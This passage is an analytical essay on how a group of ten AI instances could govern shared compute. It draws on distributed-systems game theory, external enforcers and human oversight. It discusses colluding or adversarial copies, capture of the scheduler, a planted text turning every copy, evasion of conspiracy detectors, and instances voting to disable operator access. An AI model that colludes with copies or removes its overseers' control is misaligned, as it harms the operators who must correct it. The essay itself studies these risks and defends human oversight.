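The compute group could defend its decisions in this way without an enforcer. If instance 9 uses 200 hours after the group allotted it 50, the other instances could refuse to accept its code until it has given up the same number of hours. An instance that refuses alone only delays its own work, so the group needs a usage log that everyone can read and a rule set in advance for when to refuse. Ten copies of one model may coordinate more easily than ten strangers, since each can guess how the others will react. But the threat works only on an instance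 that wants its code in the finished software.

### Groups with all three kinds of member

*BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) introduced the Byzantine–Altruistic–Rational model, which allows for adversaries, faithful members and self-interested members. It applies the model to a service in which people store backups on one another's computers. The service tolerates up to (n − 2)/3 adversaries among n members, even if all the others are self-interested. In a group of ten, that allows two adversaries, one fewer than the group could tolerate if everyone else were faithful.

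The easiest offence to punish is one that leaves signed evidence. If a member signs a promise to store a file and later signs a reply containing the wrong data, the two messages together prove its guilt to anyone. Silence is much harder to punish, because two members can disagree about whether a message was due and neither can prove it. Aiyer and colleagues discourage silence in three ways. A member refuses service to anyone who owes it a message. The protocol ensures that sending the right message takes no more resources than sending a convenient wrong one. Members who respond late have to do extra work, which the paper calls "penance".

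These methods make following the protocol each member's best choice, without making members good. They also make systems somewhat rigid and wasteful. *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Alvisi and Halpern, 2011), a review of this field, notes that such systems make computers send junk data just to equalise resource use, and don't let members join or leave.

The backup service also depends on assumptions that may not hold for AI instances. A trusted authority decides who can join. Self-interested members expect to benefit from the service for a long time and assume adversaries will treat them as badly as possible, so they don't risk making the service less reliable. They also don't collude, and Aiyer and colleagues count any who do as adversaries.

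For copies of one model, the biggest doubt is about collusion. Three self-interested copies in the same situation may each find the same profitable deviation without communicating. The group would then have three adversaries, but it can withstand only two.

### Coalitions and saboteurs together

Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, an earlier paper with the same main title, allow for collusion. They start from the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no single member can gain by departing alone, and add two requirements:

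- An equilibrium is k-resilient if no coalition of up to k members can depart from it in a way that benefits any of them.
- It is t-immune if up to t members can do anything at all without making the others worse off.

A (k, t)-robust equilibrium meets both requirements at once, so a coalition of k can't profit even if t other members do whatever would help it most. The number k limits the size of a coalition, not the number of selfish members, so even when k is 1, every member except the t adversaries can be selfish if each acts alone.

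The 2011 review describes a bargain in which everyone gets 2 if all stay. Anyone who leaves gets 1, and anyone who stays after another has left gets nothing. The bargain is resilient because no coalition, however large, can gain by leaving. But it is not immune, because a single member who leaves for no good reason reduces everyone who stays from 2 to nothing. A compute group that required unanimous votes would be similarly vulnerable.

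Full robustness requires a member's strategy to be the best one whatever the adversaries do, which is often impossible. Suppose that sending a message uses some resource, as it does for language models, which use computing power to write every word. An adversary might never answer anyone. A selfish member who knew this would save computing power by not writing to it, and so would depart from any protocol that required it to write. Abraham, Alvisi and Halpern conclude that not even one selfish member and one adversary can be tolerated under this strict definition, however large the group is. One remedy is to ignore gains below some small amount ε, on the reasonable assumption that a member won't rewrite its own software to save a few words.

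### Replacing a trusted mediator with discussion

Some problems are easy to solve with a mediator, a trusted party that hears from each member in private and tells each what to do. In the compute group, a mediator could collect honest estimates of how many hours each job needs and recommend how to divide the compute. Abraham, Dolev and colleagues ask when members can get the same result using only private messages to one another.

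Their method relies on secret sharing, which splits a secret into n pieces so that any m of them reveal it and fewer than m reveal nothing. Suppose the secret is the key that opens Monday's sealed ballots, and each of ten instances holds one piece. A selfish instance would like to receive the other nine pieces and keep its own, to learn the result before anyone else.

To prevent this, the members exchange pieces repeatedly, and in some rounds the pieces produce a dud instead of the key. Nobody can tell which kind of round it is until the pieces have arrived. If anyone withholds a piece, the exchange stops for good. Suppose an instance values learning the result together with the others at 6, learning it alone at 10 and never learning it at 0. If each round has a 50% chance of producing the real key, withholding a piece is worth 5 on average, so the instance does better by cooperating. The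 same is true for any chance below 60%.

An adversary would want the exchange to stop, so the group needs spare pieces as well as threats to stop it. Suppose there are t adversaries and a coalition of k selfish members. Together they must not be able to open the ballots, so m has to be greater than k + t. The other members must also be able to recover the key when all k + t send false pieces. Each false piece counts as two missing ones, because the others have to outweigh it as well as replace it, so m can be at most n − 2(k + t). Both conditions can hold only if n is greater than 3k + 3t.

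The group needs fewer members if it has a punishment that hurts selfish members and knows their preferences well enough to rely on it. It can then set up checks that expose false pieces, so it only has to allow for selfish members' pieces going missing. The upper limit on m becomes n − k − 2t, and n must be greater than 2k + 3t. Only the k terms shrink, because the threat of punishment doesn't deter adversaries.

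Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2007), in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, list what is possible under various conditions and prove that smaller groups can't manage in general. For ten members, their bounds allow selfish coalitions of up to the following sizes:

| What the group has | Members needed | One adversary | Two adversaries | Three adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
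| Private messages only | More than 3k + 3t | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Also a punishment and known preferences | More than 2k + 3t | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Private messages and a way to tell everyone the same thing at once | More than 2k + 2t | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Cryptography | More than k + 3t | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Cryptography and a trusted system for issuing keys | More than k + t | 8 | 7 | 6 |

The last three rows allow members to gain up to ε by cheating. The cryptographic bounds differ from the 2006 paper's bound of k + 2t for groups that also have a punishment. By that formula, four members could handle one adversary and one selfish member acting alone. The later paper proves that in general four members can do so only with a system for issuing keys. With a punishment but no cryptography, the minimum for the same task is six members.

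A zero in the table means the group has no protection against even one selfish member. If the compute group has three adversaries and only private messages, the theorems guarantee success only if all seven other instances follow the protocol out of good will. Self-interest can replace good will when there are fewer adversaries, but only if coalitions stay small, and ten copies that reason alike may be one large coalition.

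These are worst-case results, and some decisions are easier. But the bounds also assume that messages arrive on time. *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* (2018) drops this assumption, and one of its results requires n to be greater than 3k + 4t. With one adversary among ten members, k can be at most 1, so the result covers selfish members only if they act alone.

The discussion is also no better than the mediator it replaces. If three adversaries could spoil the division of hours by lying to a trusted mediator, they can spoil it the same way without one. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern acknowledge that the approach in the bottom row of the table moves trust from the mediator to the system that issues the keys.

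Someone also has to punish cheats, which usually requires some sacrifice, so a selfish member would leave it to others. The 2011 review points to research on cooperation in which some members punish simply because the rules require it. Cheating then stops being worthwhile, so almost nobody cheats and the punishers rarely have to make that sacrifice. A little good will can therefore be enough to keep many selfish members cooperating. The self-governing groups in the experiment by Niranjani and colleagues lacked such punishers, since they wrote penalties that nobody imposed.

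### Moving enforcement out of the group

A program can punish rule-breakers regardless of the burden of doing so. Ruan and Zhang divide power in AgentCity so that agents write the rules, software carries them out, and humans judge disputes and impose sanctions. An agent's owner loses money when the agent, or anything it has created, misbehaves. They argue that if each agent serves its owner, and most owners are reasonable, the whole society of agents will serve human interests.

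A deposit deters cheating if the chance of detection, multiplied by the amount the owner would lose, exceeds the profit. For example, if an owner could gain 30 hours by cheating and the chance of detection is 40%, the deposit must be more than 75 hours. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that an owner who is willing to lose money can keep misbehaving until someone detects it. So adversaries remain a problem even though the penalty falls on a human.

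The human judges form a panel of at least five, enough to outvote two bad members. They can freeze operations, order sanctions and amend the constitution. Ruan and Zhang calculate that bribing a majority of them would cost 67–80% of what the project is worth, which should discourage people seeking profit but not someone who only wants the project to fail. If the panel is corrupt and most of the agents are hostile, the design has no defence left, and its software would enforce hostile laws just as it enforces good ones.

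The design still depends on good will, but from different parties. It requires most owners and enough of the judges to act in good faith. It also requires AgentCity's clerks to be trustworthy, since they supply the evidence for debates and turn decisions into code. Ruan and Zhang did not analyse what would happen if a clerk were an adversary.

The paper also reports no results. It sets out 25 hypotheses and how experiments could refute them, but apart from small pilot studies, the experiments were still in progress. One planned test adds five agents that conspire by submitting identical rankings of the proposals, which is the easiest kind of conspiracy to detect. The detector looks for agents whose rankings are unusually similar, and its calculation assumes that honest agents' rankings are unrelated. But ten faithful copies of one model might well rank proposals almost identically, so the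 detector could wrongly flag them as conspirators.

Ghoroghi proposes preventing violations instead of punishing them. In his setting, AI agents represent a building's tenants, owners and energy suppliers. A separate program, the verifier, checks each command against the constitution before it reaches the heating or the power supply. The verifier blocks any command that breaks the rules, whatever the agent's motives. The compute group's preventive scheduler would play the same role.

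Blocking commands doesn't guarantee results, however. The verifier predicts temperatures with a simulation of the building, which can be wrong, and a cold night can push a room below its limit even if every command was lawful. Ghoroghi therefore wants the system to keep monitoring after it approves a command, and to have a safe fallback whenever it refuses one. The fallback needs as much care as the rule, because if the scheduler responded to every invalid plan by keeping last week's division, an adversary who liked that division could keep it in force by getting an error into each new plan.

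Sharing capacity also gives agents a reason to rush in first, because each approved command can use up some of the spare heat or power that later commands need. A scheduler that limits total weekly hours but not each member's hours would have the same weakness, because an adversary could use up the hours by Monday night without breaking any rules.

The constitution also has to say which rules are hard to change. Ghoroghi would make a rule hard to change if, in the worst case, letting present members change it would do more harm than being stuck with it, especially if the harm would fall on people who are absent. By this test, the compute group should be able to change its division of hours every week, but not the list of voters or the limits in the scheduler. Ghoroghi offers a research agenda and reports no experiments on how well such a system would work.

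### Who controls the enforcer?

Ghoroghi describes the verifier as an institution that itself needs governing, and leaves open who should audit it and what members can do when it wrongly blocks a command. No single member can safely control the compute group's enforcer, the scheduler. If seven votes can change the scheduler, three adversaries can't do so alone, but an attack that turns all ten copies into adversaries would capture it along with the vote. If only the operator can change it, the members have to trust the operator, as they already trust whoever issues their voting keys.

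The group could require both seven votes and the operator's approval for any change. An attacker would then have to obtain both. This would also slow legitimate changes, and it would not stop the operator from shutting the whole group down.

In AgentCity, agents decide what work gets done but not the rules others use to judge them. Ruan and Zhang say they claim self-governance only for rules about tasks, not for the reform of institutions. One of their tables goes further and lists the right to self-govern as satisfied because outsiders can't override the agents' contracts. That is hard to reconcile with a panel that can freeze operations and amend the constitution.

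Such a group governs itself roughly as a town council does. The council makes real decisions, but a national government sets its powers and could abolish it. The compute group's votes would be real decisions if the scheduler carried them out automatically and the operator intervened only for reasons published in advance, but they would be only suggestions if the operator regularly reversed results it disliked.

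### Should humans keep the final say?

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, from January 2026, asks the company's models to give very high priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current period of AI development, and generally to put this ahead of their other values when they conflict. A model may object openly and refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it should not use deception or sabotage, or try to escape monitoring, to get its way. Anthropic reasons that training is imperfect, so a model may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values without knowing it, and humans need to be able to correct them. The company bases its own role in this oversight on its legal responsibility for the models, not on any special wisdom.

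The document applies the same standard to work with other instances. A model should not help other AIs, including copies of itself, undermine oversight, and it should not go along with a group of agents that is drifting toward something harmful. Under these rules, if the compute group ran on Claude and voted ten to nothing to disable the operator's access to the scheduler, each instance should still refuse.

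There is a good argument for this limit even if the members are usually trustworthy. If one planted text turned all ten copies, nobody inside the group would be left to object. An operator who had not read the text could still stop the machines, inspect the instances' memories and restore clean copies.

Human control has its own weak points. Ruan and Zhang count hostile human owners among the adversaries, and an operator with the final say is a single target for bribery or theft. Agents also act much faster than people can review them, so AgentCity has software freeze suspicious work at once, and humans judge it afterwards.

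Those who favour more autonomy can also point out that when agents belong to many people, no one human has the authority to direct them all. Rules that agents make themselves may also work better. Ruan and Zhang cite research by Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues, who found that people obey rules they made themselves more than identical rules that others impose. In her experiments on shared resources, groups achieved 37% of the possible benefit without communication, and 97–100% when they could talk repeatedly and choose their own sanctions. A 2025 replication with language-model agents, which Ruan and Zhang also cite, only partly supports these findings. The agents achieved 100% of the possible benefit with agreements and sanctions, but failed when they could only talk.

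The repeated game also gives a reason to grant instances autonomy. An instance with a share in decisions has a selfish reason to comply, because it has that share to lose. If an instance can never win a decision or keep anything it has gained, self-interest will make it obey only while it has no chance of winning a fight, so an operator who gives it nothing has to rely entirely on control or on the instance's good will.

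This is a good reason to give self-interested instances guaranteed hours, real votes and a way to appeal. It is a weaker reason to give them the final say, because a losing camp can have enough at stake to comply even if it doesn't control the scheduler. It is not a reason to trust an adversary, which would use any extra authority to do more damage.

Anthropic says it aims to give its models more autonomy as trust increases. It also accepts that its present priorities have a drawback, because a model that never resists oversight won't do so even when resisting would be right. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what evidence should justify trust. Months of sensible votes don't rule out a patient adversary. An operator would learn more by inspecting the instances' memories or testing them with harmful proposals.

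The operator could also first give the group authority over decisions that are easy to undo. A bad division of hours lasts a week, but if the group removes the operator's access to the scheduler, the operator may have no way to get it back.
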